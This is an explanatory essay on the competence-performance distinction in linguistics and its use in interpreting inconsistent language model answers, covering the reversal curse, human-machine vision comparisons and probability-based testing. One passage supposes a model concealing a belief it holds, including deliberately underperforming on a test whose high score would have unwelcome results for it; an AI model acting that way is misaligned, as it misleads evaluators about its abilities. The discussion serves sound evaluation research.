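# Competence and performance: how to interpret inconsistent answers from language models

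## What does it mean to know something and fail to show it?

In linguistics, competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is the speaker's use of it on particular occasions. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) because people make mistakes in languages they know perfectly well. It also applies outside language. A pianist who knows a sonata may play a wrong note, and a student who knows the date of a battle may fail to recall it in an exam. In this wider sense, competence is the knowledge or capacity a system has, regardless of how well it shows it, and performance is what the system does on a particular occasion, under that occasion's limits and distractions.

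Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. One interpretation, which applies Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, is that the model had the knowledge all along but something kept it from producing the right answer the second time. This is called a performance explanation. There are other interpretations, including that the model never had the knowledge.

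### Chomsky's distinction

Linguistic theory, as Chomsky defined it, describes an "ideal speaker-listener" who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by distraction, lapses of attention and limits of memory. Real speech depends on several factors besides competence, so a recording of ordinary conversation contains false starts, broken rules and sentences whose plan changes halfway through. The linguist, like a child learning to talk, has to work out the underlying system of rules from this material. Asking speakers does not settle what the rules are, because people can be wrong about their own competence.

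A slip of the tongue is a simple case of knowing something and failing to show it. If a tired native speaker of English asks for "a tup of kea", nobody concludes that she doesn't know the words "cup" and "tea". She corrects herself at once, gets the phrase right a minute later, and would notice the mistake if someone else made it. A momentary lapse explains all of this better than ignorance does.

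Sentences with clauses nested inside clauses are a harder case. "The dog the cat was scratching was yelping" is clumsy but clear. Nesting one more clause gives "The dog the cat the fox was chasing was scratching was yelping". *Pronouncing and comprehending center-embedded sentences*, by the linguist Janet Dean Fodor (2013), takes this example from the psychologist Thomas Bever. Most readers cannot make sense of it at normal speed, even though it just means that a fox was chasing a cat, the cat was scratching a dog, and the dog was yelping.

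Tiredness cannot explain the trouble, since nearly everyone has it every time. Chomsky separated two properties of sentences. Acceptability, which belongs to performance, means that people find a sentence natural and understand it immediately, without pencil and paper. Grammaticality, which belongs to competence, means that the rules of the language generate the sentence. On his account, the double nesting is grammatical but unacceptable, so people's trouble with it does not show that English grammar forbids it.

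Chomsky blamed memory partly because the rules of English allow the hard sentence. A speaker can put a relative clause after a noun, and the hard sentence does this twice. Excluding it would require a special restriction. Chomsky argued that the obvious one, a limit on how often a rule may apply, does not work because the same difficulty can arise when several different rules apply once each.

"The dog that the cat that the fox was chasing was scratching was yelping" is hard to follow because of its word order, not its number of clauses. "The fox was chasing the cat that was scratching the dog that was yelping" has the same three clauses, and readers follow it easily. In the nested version, the reader meets three nouns (dog, cat, fox) before any verb, and has to remember all three and then pair them with their verbs in reverse order. Chomsky pointed to mathematical results showing that a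 device with limited memory can process any number of chained clauses, but that nesting eventually exceeds its capacity. So a memory limit, which people have anyway, explains why readers fail on nested sentences but not on chained ones. A reader with time and a pencil can also work out the nested sentence, which would be hard to explain if she lacked the grammar for it.

The details are still in dispute. Chomsky noted that finite memory explains why nesting is hard, but not why nesting a phrase inside another of the same type seems even harder. To explain this, he assumed that the mental procedure for analyzing one kind of phrase cannot easily start again while it is already running. He and the psychologist George Miller had earlier proposed that a procedure can interrupt itself once but not twice, which seemed arbitrary to Bever. Bever attributed the difficulty to the cat being both the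 subject of "scratching" and the object of "chasing". Fodor attributes it to rhythm and intonation, since the sentence does not divide well into natural spoken phrases.

The memory account also has trouble with a difference between English and German readers. In *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*, Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2009) reported seven reading experiments on double nestings with the middle verb missing. Leaving out the verb made the sentences easier to process in English and harder in German. A common explanation of the English result is that an overloaded memory loses track of the expected verb, but a memory limit shared by all readers doesn't explain why German readers differ. Chomsky, Bever and Fodor nevertheless agree that the reader's grammar is intact, though they disagree about what interferes with its use.

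Usage-based linguists, who hold that grammar grows out of experience with language, reject the distinction between competence and performance. Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The language faculty that wasn't*, object that Chomsky's approach posits a grammar that generates many sentences nobody could understand or would ever say, and then uses performance to explain why those sentences never occur. Their main evidence is that people vary in how well they understand nested sentences. People with more education understand complex ones better, training improves comprehension of simpler ones, and Spanish and English readers differ in how hard they find the same construction. They argue that memory limits could explain all this only if speakers of different languages had different memories. They conclude that handling nested clauses is a skill people learn from the particular constructions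 they encounter and from limited generalizations over them.

The linguist Fred Karlsson drew a similar conclusion from written texts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011), he found that sentences with three layers of clauses, like the one about the dog, are extremely rare and that sentences with four never occur in naturally composed writing. He proposed that the grammar itself allows no more than three.

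As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out, nearly all linguists are happy to set aside sporadic errors, such as slips of the tongue. The critics object to setting aside the standing limits on memory and processing, so the dispute concerns failures that happen regularly under conditions one can specify. A language model's failure on one wording of a question is of this kind if it happens nearly every time.

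### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user supplies a prompt, the text the model responds to, and the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. The software then samples a token, meaning it picks one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text.

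Because of sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. If a model answers "Oasis" to a question with probability 0.6, then exactly one of two runs will give that answer 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A single answer is therefore weak evidence about the model's distribution over answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study of factual knowledge in 13 language models, collected eight responses to every question.

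A base model is trained only to predict the next token across a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests, which makes it a post-trained model. A base model may respond to a question by writing more questions, as if extending a quiz. When a researcher tests for a fact by giving a post-trained model half a sentence, the model may complete it sensibly without stating that fact. Calderon and colleagues met this problem, so they also turned each unfinished sentence into a question and gave it to the models after the original passage.

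Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called thinking, before the final answer. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so the thinking becomes part of the context for the answer. A model that has first listed several bands from Manchester is, in effect, responding to a longer prompt.

### What counts as inconsistency

A model's answers can be inconsistent in several ways. It may answer the same prompt differently on different samples, or give different answers to two wordings of one question. It may answer a question correctly in one direction but not in the other. Its choices may also not fit its stated beliefs, as when it puts the chance of rain at 90 percent and then picks a site without shelter for a picnic that afternoon.

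Different answers are inconsistent only when the questions are the same in substance. A model makes no mistake, for example, if it gives the boiling point of water as 100 degrees to one person and 212 to another who asked for Fahrenheit.

A model may be able to recall a fact in one direction but not the other. Calderon and colleagues give an example, meant as an illustration and not as a measured result. The English rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model might correctly complete a sentence that begins with the band and stops just before the club's name, yet be unable to say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A direct question asks for the thing mentioned later in the source text, and a reverse question asks for the thing mentioned earlier. Researchers call the failure on reverse questions the reversal curse.

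The two outputs need not contradict each other. If the model answers the reverse question with "The Stone Roses", another Manchester band, both statements could be true, because two bands can start out at the same club. The outputs are still inconsistent in a looser sense, because someone who knew where Oasis first played, and had it in mind, would have answered "Oasis".

### Five readings of the Oasis pair

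A model might correctly complete a sentence about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, then name the wrong band in a new conversation. The belief that it was Oasis may be absent, weak, blocked, changed by the context, or concealed.

If the model lacks the belief, its completion is most likely a guess. When the preceding text describes a young Manchester band in the early 1990s, the Boardwalk is a reasonable guess for any such band. One could check for this by putting another band's name in the passage and seeing whether the completion stays the same. Calderon and colleagues tried to keep such cases out of their data by selecting facts that the preceding text does not give away. The model could also lack the belief without guessing. Its weights might contain a tendency to continue "Oasis" with "Boardwalk" but not "Boardwalk" with "Oasis", and one could reasonably deny that so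 narrow a tendency amounts to believing anything about Oasis.

Beliefs also come in degrees, and this one may be weak. The model might give "Oasis" a probability of 0.3 as the answer to the reverse question and "The Stone Roses" a probability of 0.4. Most samples would then be wrong, but a steady minority would be right. The model would still complete the passage correctly, because the passage had already narrowed the possibilities. In this case, nothing prevents the model from showing what it knows. Its wrong answers reflect how little it has to go on, and a mild suggestion to the contrary should be enough to change them.

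On the blocked reading, the model holds the belief at full strength, but the reverse question fails to bring it out. This is like having a name on the tip of your tongue and recognizing it the moment someone else says it. Removing the obstacle without supplying the fact should bring the answer back. One can let the model think first or have it choose from a list of four bands, although a guess from the list will be right a quarter of the time. Whether models store facts that they fail to state is an empirical question. Calderon and colleagues report that lists remove the disadvantage of reverse questions and that thinking especially helps with these questions.

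A prompt can also change what the model believes. The weights stay fixed, but the model's computation also depends on the prompt, so it may have one view after a page of band history and another after a transcript in which a quiz contestant confidently said something false. People who change their minds on hearing new testimony have not failed to express a belief, and the same would be true of the model. If the model's belief has changed, its answers to related questions should change too. For example, if someone asks where Oasis first played, in the same conversation as the wrong answer, the model should now name some other venue. If it still names the Boardwalk, the context has not changed the belief.

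Finally, the model may have the belief and be able to produce it, but give a different answer because training has favored withholding it. This is far-fetched for music trivia, but less so for dangerous information or for a test on which a high score would have unwelcome results for the model. Concealment looks like a block from outside, since in both cases the model has the belief but doesn't state it. However, concealment should depend on who is asking and what the answer would lead to, while a block should depend on how the question is phrased.

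Both readings may be true of a single wrong answer, since a weak belief is presumably easier to block than a strong one.

### The performance explanation as an argument

The performance explanation is the blocked reading. For the Oasis pair it runs as follows.

1. In one context, the model outputs that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk.
2. It does so because it believes this, and not because of a guess or a cue in the prompt.
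3. The belief is strong enough that, if nothing interfered, the model would answer "Oasis" when someone asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.
4. The model still has the belief when someone asks that question.
5. The model gives a wrong answer because an auxiliary factor, which is a cause of failure that is not part of the ability being tested, interferes with retrieving or expressing the belief. Here the factor is the reversed direction of the question.
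6. Therefore the wrong answer is a failure of performance, and it does not count against the belief attribution, which is the statement that the model believes that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

Premise 1 is an observation, and the other four are interpretations that someone could dispute. Someone who thinks the model was guessing would reject premise 2, someone who thinks the belief is weak would reject premise 3, and someone who thinks the prompt changed the belief would reject premise 4. Someone who suspects concealment can accept the first four premises and reject premise 5, because on that view the model could have expressed the belief but training led it to do otherwise.

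Premises 3 and 4, together with the wrong answer, already imply that something interfered, so anyone who assumes both can infer an obstacle without having looked for one. Premise 5 therefore names a particular factor. The claim that the direction of the question caused the error can turn out false, for instance if the model does just as badly when the same question is asked in the direct order.

The two cases from linguistics have support on these points that the Oasis pair lacks. The woman who asked for "a tup of kea" corrected herself within seconds, which is good evidence that she had the knowledge when she slipped, as premise 4 requires. The reader who fails on the nested sentence succeeds with a single nested clause, which shows that she has the rule, and memory limits also show up in tasks unrelated to grammar. Taken alone, the two outputs about a club in Manchester establish only premise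 1 and that the model failed.

Another difference is that by competence Chomsky meant a system of rules that covers indefinitely many sentences, so a speaker who stumbles over one sentence has shown her command of the rules in thousands of others. But the evidence for a belief about where one band first played has to come from a handful of questions about Oasis and the Boardwalk, and each one that the model fails leaves less support for premise 2.

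## Which differences between humans and machines turned out to be superficial?

Psychologists who study infants and animals often have to decide whether a failure shows that an ability is missing. Their subjects cannot explain what went wrong, so the researchers change the test and see whether the failure goes away. Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare humans with machines should do the same.

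Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote mainly about image classifiers, which are neural networks that label pictures. By 2020 the best ones came close to human accuracy on standard tests, and some neuroscientists treated them as models of the human visual system. But they also made mistakes that no person would make. A classifier labeled a photograph of an overturned school bus on a wintry road "snowplow", and many classifiers gave the label "elephant" to a cat with the texture of elephant skin. Critics took such errors as evidence that the machines process images in a fundamentally different way. Firestone replied that different behavior can come from similar abilities, because people and machines work under different constraints.

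### Infants and a chimpanzee

Babies drop their favorite toys, but they would do so even if they knew that unsupported objects fall, because they have poor control over their hands. Amy Needham and Renée Baillargeon (1993), whose experiment Firestone cites, avoided this problem by measuring how long infants looked at things. Infants aged four and a half months looked longer at an object that floated in midair than at one that rested on a surface, as if the floating object surprised them. Firestone concludes that infants know about gravity and that their clumsiness hides it.

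Changing a test to remove a superficial obstacle can also produce evidence that the subject lacks the ability. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers do not start speaking English, but this may be because their vocal tracts cannot produce the sounds. In the 1970s, researchers therefore placed a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with the same amount of experience, and he never learned the rules that let signers put phrases inside other phrases.

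Nim's vocal tract could not explain this, since signing doesn't use it. Firestone therefore thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. He allows that an even more accommodating test might someday show otherwise. But each time researchers remove an obstacle and performance doesn't improve, they rule out one explanation other than a missing ability.

### Making the comparison fair

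Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" when it allows for the constraints on both humans and machines. Researchers can impose a human limitation on the machine, impose a machine's limitation on people, or give each its own version of the task. He illustrates each approach with an experiment that reduced an apparent difference.

Some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision comes from the limits of the human eye. Small changes to an image can switch a classifier's answer from "orange" to "power drill" even when a person sees no difference between the two versions. But the classifier receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person sees the image through a screen and a retina that both lose detail, and some of the changes are too small to alter what an ordinary screen displays. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) put a simulated retina in front of several standard classifiers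 and searched for changes that still altered the answer. To turn "cat" into "dog", they had to add features that look doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also classified it as a dog. The result concerns quick glances, and Firestone does not expect it to explain every image that misleads a machine but not a person.

Classifiers confidently apply labels such as "crossword puzzle" to computer-generated patterns that look meaningless to people. A person could call such a pattern "gray bars on a swirling background", but a classifier must choose the best match from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people the same restriction. Participants saw a pattern with the classifier's label and one or more others drawn at random from the list, such as "bagel" or "starfish". They picked the classifier's label more often than they would have by chance. This is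 a fairly easy test, since the pattern only has to look more like a crossword than like a starfish. Still, it shows that the label is not arbitrary and that people can see some of the resemblance it is based on.

The third experiment used different images for people and machines. People can recognize an airplane from a small patch of a photograph that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch gets any smaller. Ullman and colleagues (2016) found that the accuracy of classifiers declines gradually on the same patches, and concluded that only people rely on indivisible "atoms" of recognition. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues (2020) chose patches by testing a classifier instead, its accuracy dropped just as sharply. People and classifiers evidently rely on different parts of an image, as Firestone grants, but he considers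 this a smaller difference than the one Ullman and colleagues proposed.

Firestone also cites the case of the cat with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on images whose textures were useless as a guide to the object, and these classifiers then labeled the cat by its shape. Firestone says that the earlier classifiers could have used shape but that their training never required it. However, this experiment seems to measure something different from the other three, which changed only the test. It changed the training, and therefore the network's weights, so it shows that such networks can learn to use shape, but not that the original ones already had that ability but did not display it.

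### Same or different

Firestone also describes a failure that he thinks none of these adjustments can explain. The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test consists of 23 puzzles about simple shapes, whose answers depend on relations such as one shape lying inside another. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time, on these puzzles. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but all nine performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People needed six examples to learn one such puzzle, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

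Giving the networks human limitations would not help, because people do better than they do, and Kim and colleagues had ruled out sharpness of vision as the cause. People and networks chose between the same two labels, so the choice of labels was not the problem either. The images did not seem to favor human viewers. Ducklings, pigeons and insects can also do similar tasks. Firestone concluded that these networks lacked the ability, much as Nim lacked language.

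Later work supports this conclusion for the networks of that period. According to *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), Puebla and Bowers (2022) found that convolutional networks, including larger and deeper ones, could judge sameness in images similar to those they were trained on but did much worse on other kinds of images. A network that had learned the relation itself should have done well on both.

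Kim and colleagues overgeneralized when they attributed a "fundamental inability" to feedforward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) tested vision transformers, which are also feedforward but use the architecture behind language models. These had first learned to match images with captions, a method called CLIP. After further training on pairs of squiggles, the best one judged sameness correctly across all the unfamiliar kinds of image in the study. Convolutional networks did not generalize as well, even with CLIP. The 2025 paper on convolutional networks reports that they too can learn the relation through meta-learning, in which a network gets better at learning new tasks by training on many related ones.

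Learning from few examples has been harder to achieve. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports that networks can solve the puzzles almost perfectly after a very large number of training examples, but that solving them from the small number people get remains a challenge.

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, still have trouble with some versions of the task. In *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model from Alibaba, matched a squiggle to its exact copy 41 percent of the time. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity, recovered the right answer 64 percent of the time. The difference suggests that the model sometimes had the information but failed to use it. For the even smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, the figures were 31 and 36 percent, which is much weaker evidence for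 a performance explanation.

Two other ways of reading the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B found the match every time. The two squiggles were identical pixel for pixel, so any method that compares their internal codes will detect the match, whether or not the model can make that comparison itself. *Seen but Unsaid* therefore treats the perfect scores as a measurement of the input rather than evidence that the model knew the answer every time.

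In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT, Claude and Gemini models and three families of open models match pictures by the objects in them or by the relation between those objects. Larger and more capable models leaned more toward the relation, as children do with age. Removing random variation from the individual objects also shifted models toward the relation. Inside the models, the researchers found an early process that sorts images by surface features and a later, competing one that sorts them by relation. A model that matches by object may therefore have some grasp of the relation that the surface features override. But the effect of size suggests that smaller models have less of the ability to begin with.

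### Nested sentences in language models

Nested clauses, Chomsky's example of a performance failure in people, also led to a dispute over what language models lack. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "are" has to agree with "keys", and "holds" has to agree with "man". Researchers give a language model the sentence up to a verb and check whether it assigns the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one.

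Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested an older type of Italian language model that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They found that only a few of its 1,300 units track whether a distant noun is singular or plural. They predicted that when one noun and its verb were nested inside another pair, these units would still be storing the outer noun's number when the inner noun arrived, so the model would get the inner verb wrong. When one noun was singular and the other plural, the model got the inner verb wrong more often than right. The 61 native Italian speakers also made more mistakes on the inner verb, but they stayed above chance.

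The same problem showed up in GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of it in English. All four made almost no errors on the inner verb when it came right after its noun. With three words in between, such as "near the cabinets", all four fell below chance when a singular inner noun stood between two plural ones. The title's comparison with humans relies on the earlier experiment in Italian.

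The Italian participants got instructions, 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and feedback on whether each answer was right. The models got only the beginning of the test sentence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how Andrew Lampinen tried to even this out by giving Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, several example sentences before each test item. Chinchilla then did better than the human participants, even on the hardest sentences. When Lampinen reanalyzed the human data, he found that people seemed to do little better than chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after their training.

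Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, which could also explain the improvement. But Millière notes that the even larger GPT-3 could not beat chance on the same kind of sentence without examples. The examples therefore probably made a large difference.

It is less clear whether the example sentences revealed an ability or taught one. A few sentences cannot teach a model English grammar, but they might show it which noun matters in this particular pattern. The same doubt applies to the human participants, who practiced and got feedback. The comparison also put people at a disadvantage, since they had to spot a wrong verb while the words flashed by at two per second. Lampinen's results remove the evidence that people handle these sentences better than language models do, but they do not establish that either could handle any depth of nesting.

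### Judging machines against an idealized human

Lampinen's reanalysis shows why human performance needs checking too. The philosopher Cameron Buckner had already complained that critics skip this step. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), he uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals or machines by an exaggerated idea of what humans can do. In some studies comparing children with chimpanzees, for example, the children sat on a caregiver's lap while the chimpanzees dealt with a stranger behind Plexiglas. Researchers who assume human ability doesn't depend on such support are likely to overlook the difference.

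Buckner applies this to several criticisms of neural networks, including that they need far more data than people do. A widely used training set for image classifiers contains 14 million labeled pictures, whereas an infant seems to learn about a new toy from a single encounter. But human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images per second, or at least 6,000 in ten minutes, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Buckner estimates that ten minutes with a toy may amount to tens of thousands of training examples. The estimate is rough, and he admits it is hard to say what should count as an example for a person.

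Another criticism is that networks cannot explain their decisions. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants choose an option, and the experimenter then distracts them and hands them a different one. Most justify a choice they never made, often without noticing the switch. People's explanations of their own decisions are therefore a poor standard for judging machines.

Buckner's arguments do not show that networks think as people do, and he says he does not aim to show this. He also warns that people can define a competence to suit their conclusion. Some critics have said that networks do no "real" learning because they cannot demonstrate what they have learned from formal definitions. Buckner points out that, by that standard, children do not really learn to walk or talk. He leaves language out of his discussion, but *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes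 a related mistake with language models, that of assuming every failure on a test shows a missing ability.

The figures for the same-or-different puzzles also make people look like somewhat faster learners than they are, because adults who solve a puzzle after six examples have been comparing objects all their lives. But a lack of experience does not explain the poor results of the 2018 networks. Ducklings can learn to tell same from different soon after hatching, with very little experience, and the best network had a million examples of the puzzle itself.

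Fair comparison can lower a machine's score as well as raise it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that skeptics mostly use the competence-performance distinction to dismiss successes. In 2023, Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether a reader understands that a character holds a false belief. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories that still required reasoning about false beliefs, and language models' scores dropped considerably. Well-known versions of these stories were almost certainly in GPT-3's training data, so it could have done well on them without understanding beliefs. It is also possible that GPT-3 did understand beliefs and the changes distracted it, but Millière and Buckner say that claims of this kind need independent evidence, which researchers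 rarely provide even when the claims are about people.

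## Does a language model have a competence separate from its performance?

In people, grammar and working memory are separate, so one can fail while the other stays intact. A language model has no such obvious division, because the weights that hold whatever it knows about English also interpret the prompt and produce the answer. Anyone who claims that a model's competence was intact when it answered wrongly should be able to say what that competence consists of and what kept the model from using it.

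### Sentence probabilities and prompted answers

Hu and Levy (2023) make the most concrete proposal, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They suggest that a model's competence is the information in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and that its performance is how it responds to questions.

One of their examples is the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A researcher who wants to know whether a model has the rule that "every child" takes a singular verb can skip the conversation and compute how probable the model makes each sentence. For a model that reads from left to right, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

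P(Every child has studied) = P(Every) × P(child | Every) × P(has | Every child) × P(studied | Every child has)

The ungrammatical sentence has the same first two factors, so the comparison depends on the rest. Suppose that after "Every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 0.03 and "have" a probability of 0.0005, and that "studied" is equally probable after either verb. The grammatical sentence is then 60 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, and the model passes.

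The researcher can also ask the model directly. Hu and Levy showed models both sentences, numbered, asked which was the better English sentence and told them to reply with 1 or 2. They then compared the probabilities of the two digits. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always gave "1" the higher probability would score 50 percent, the same as guessing. To answer correctly, a model has to apply the rule about verbs, interpret "better" as intended and connect its judgment to the right digit.

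Hu and Levy tried this on 735 pairs of sentences with six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 series and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Comparing sentence probabilities nearly always gave the highest score. The less a prompt resembled next-word prediction, the more weakly the answers correlated with those probability comparisons. They conclude that a model's failure on a question about grammar is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the rule.

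Extra demands in a test lower young children's scores more than older children's. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that such demands would also affect less capable models more. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. As predicted, the gap between the two ways of testing grammar was smaller in larger models, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and two of the five model families stayed near chance on the questions at every size. The evidence from word prediction is stronger. As one model, OLMo 7B, was trained, its direct predictions of the next word soon stopped improving much, while its answers to questions about the next word kept getting better. One would expect this if answering questions about words is a further skill that a model learns later.

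The method also works outside grammar. According to a study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a base model may be unable to answer a false-belief test in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different endings.

But a test with fewer demands can also make a model look more competent than it is. In one of Hu and Frank's puzzles, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. In the easier version of this test, a model passes if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. On such puzzles, the small models gave right answers a slightly higher probability than tempting ones, but they gave strange answers a much higher probability than either. The larger models strongly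 favored the tempting answers. The small models probably did better because they were too weak to make the tempting mistake, not because they were better at reflective reasoning.

### Are the probabilities a performance too?

A model's answer of "1" also comes from its next-token probabilities. Hu and Levy's distinction is therefore between the probabilities that follow one kind of text and those that follow another. It is not obvious why the first should count as knowledge and the second as behavior. Millière holds that the effects of poor testing methods are not directly equivalent to the distinction Chomsky's followers draw between competence and performance. In people, many failures come from temporary factors, such as distraction, that experimenters can remove.

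GPT-2's errors on nested sentences illustrate the difficulty. Researchers measured them in the probabilities, so the model had no question to misunderstand, and under Hu and Levy's proposal the errors would count as failures of competence. But example sentences probably helped Chinchilla with the same construction, and if so, they did it by changing the probabilities it gave to the verbs. The probability of a sentence depends on the text before it. Hu and Levy specify sentences in isolation, but presenting a sentence with no text before it is also a choice of context, and an unusual one for a model trained to hold conversations.

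Researchers also have to decide how to compute the probabilities. Flan-T5 does not work like the left-to-right models, so Hu and Levy hid each word of a sentence in turn and added up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the missing words. Hu and Frank added up the logarithms for some answers and averaged them for others, because longer answers tend to be less probable. These choices are sensible, but they are part of the design of the test, like the wording of a question.

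Another objection is that probable sentences and grammatical sentences are not the same. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical but improbable, while "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is ungrammatical but fairly probable, because people often make the verb agree with the nearest noun. Ziv, Lan and colleagues argue that asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't avoid the problem, because this only measures the probability of "yes" after the question.

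Comparing two sentences that differ in one word helps, because a rare noun or an unusual subject then affects both equally. Ziv and colleagues use such pairs for constructions where probability and correctness mostly agree. They still call the test extremely lenient, because a model passes no matter how slightly it prefers the grammatical sentence.

Linguists who hear a person say the sentence about the cabinet usually blame performance, since the speaker knows that "keys" is plural. But if a model makes "is" more probable than "are" in the same place, Hu and Levy's proposal implies that the model's competence is at fault. Measuring probabilities removes one auxiliary factor, the awkward question, but the proposal leaves no way to say that anything else interfered.

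It would also prevent researchers from measuring the competence of many commercial models. Hu and Levy could not include ChatGPT or GPT-4 in their study, because OpenAI did not supply token probabilities for its chat models.

### Competence under ideal conditions

Competence can also be defined by what a model could do in better circumstances. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They avoid the word "knowledge" because a critic could object that it properly applies only to people.

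On this definition, auxiliary factors are whatever makes the actual conditions worse than ideal. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds in language models. Task demands are extra requirements such as Hu and Levy's numbered question. Limits on computation matter when a model has to answer immediately, because it gets only one pass through the network for each token, and some problems need more steps than that. They compare this to a student who cannot solve a math problem in her head but can with pen and paper. Interference occurs when a network has learned a good method but another process disrupts it, as a bilingual child's other language can intrude on a vocabulary test. In small networks that learn a simple kind of arithmetic, memorized answers can get in the way of a general method the network has already learned.

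People could use such a list to excuse any failure, so Millière and Rathkopf propose a test. A failure counts against the competence if it comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes, and is auxiliary if it comes from other parts. The test makes sense, but applying it takes detailed knowledge of how the network works, which researchers rarely have. For the numbered question, Millière and Rathkopf instead rely on the conceptual argument that following the rules of grammar and reporting judgments about them are different abilities.

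*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, applies the same distinction to inferences from failure. A failure suggests that a model lacks a capacity only if the failure can't be explained equally well by assuming the model has the capacity. An alternative explanation that is merely possible does not block the inference.

### What a model would do if it tried

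Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from a common philosophical account of human abilities, on which a person can do something if she would succeed when she tried. They treat the model as the mathematical function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They count the prompt, the sampling method and the software that splits text into tokens as background conditions. On their account, the function stays the same when performance varies.

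Harding and Sharadin reject the view that a model can add if there are some conditions under which it reliably gives correct sums, because a prompt can produce a right answer by accident. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model outputs the correct answer without adding anything.

They therefore count only the outputs that are best explained by the model attempting the task. To check, a researcher makes one change that should affect the answer and another that should not. A model that is adding should change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model instructed to output 57 fails the check because it also gives 57 for the new sum. The researcher chooses the check in advance and discards the outputs that fail it. The model has the capability if the remaining outputs are reliably correct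 under at least one set of conditions.

Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as a convenient label and don't claim that models try in the way people do. An advantage of their account is that wrong answers can count as attempts. A model that gives 56 for 23 plus 34 and 57 for 24 plus 34 responds to the numbers but gets the sums wrong, so its errors are evidence that it cannot add, and researchers cannot dismiss them by claiming that it was doing something else. If most outputs fail the check, though, few remain to judge by, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution.

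On this account, it is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because success under a single set of conditions is enough. Showing that the model lacks the ability would require trying every prompt and sampling method, so repeated failures can only make it less likely that the model has the ability.

### Would more time help with nested clauses?

Some linguists deny that the distinction applies to language models. Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, argued in 2023 that when a model fails, its competence is at fault, and that "further time and resources are of no use" to it. Hu and Levy take him to mean that the network always computes the next token's probabilities in full, without distraction, and that these probabilities depend only on the architecture, the weights and the preceding text.

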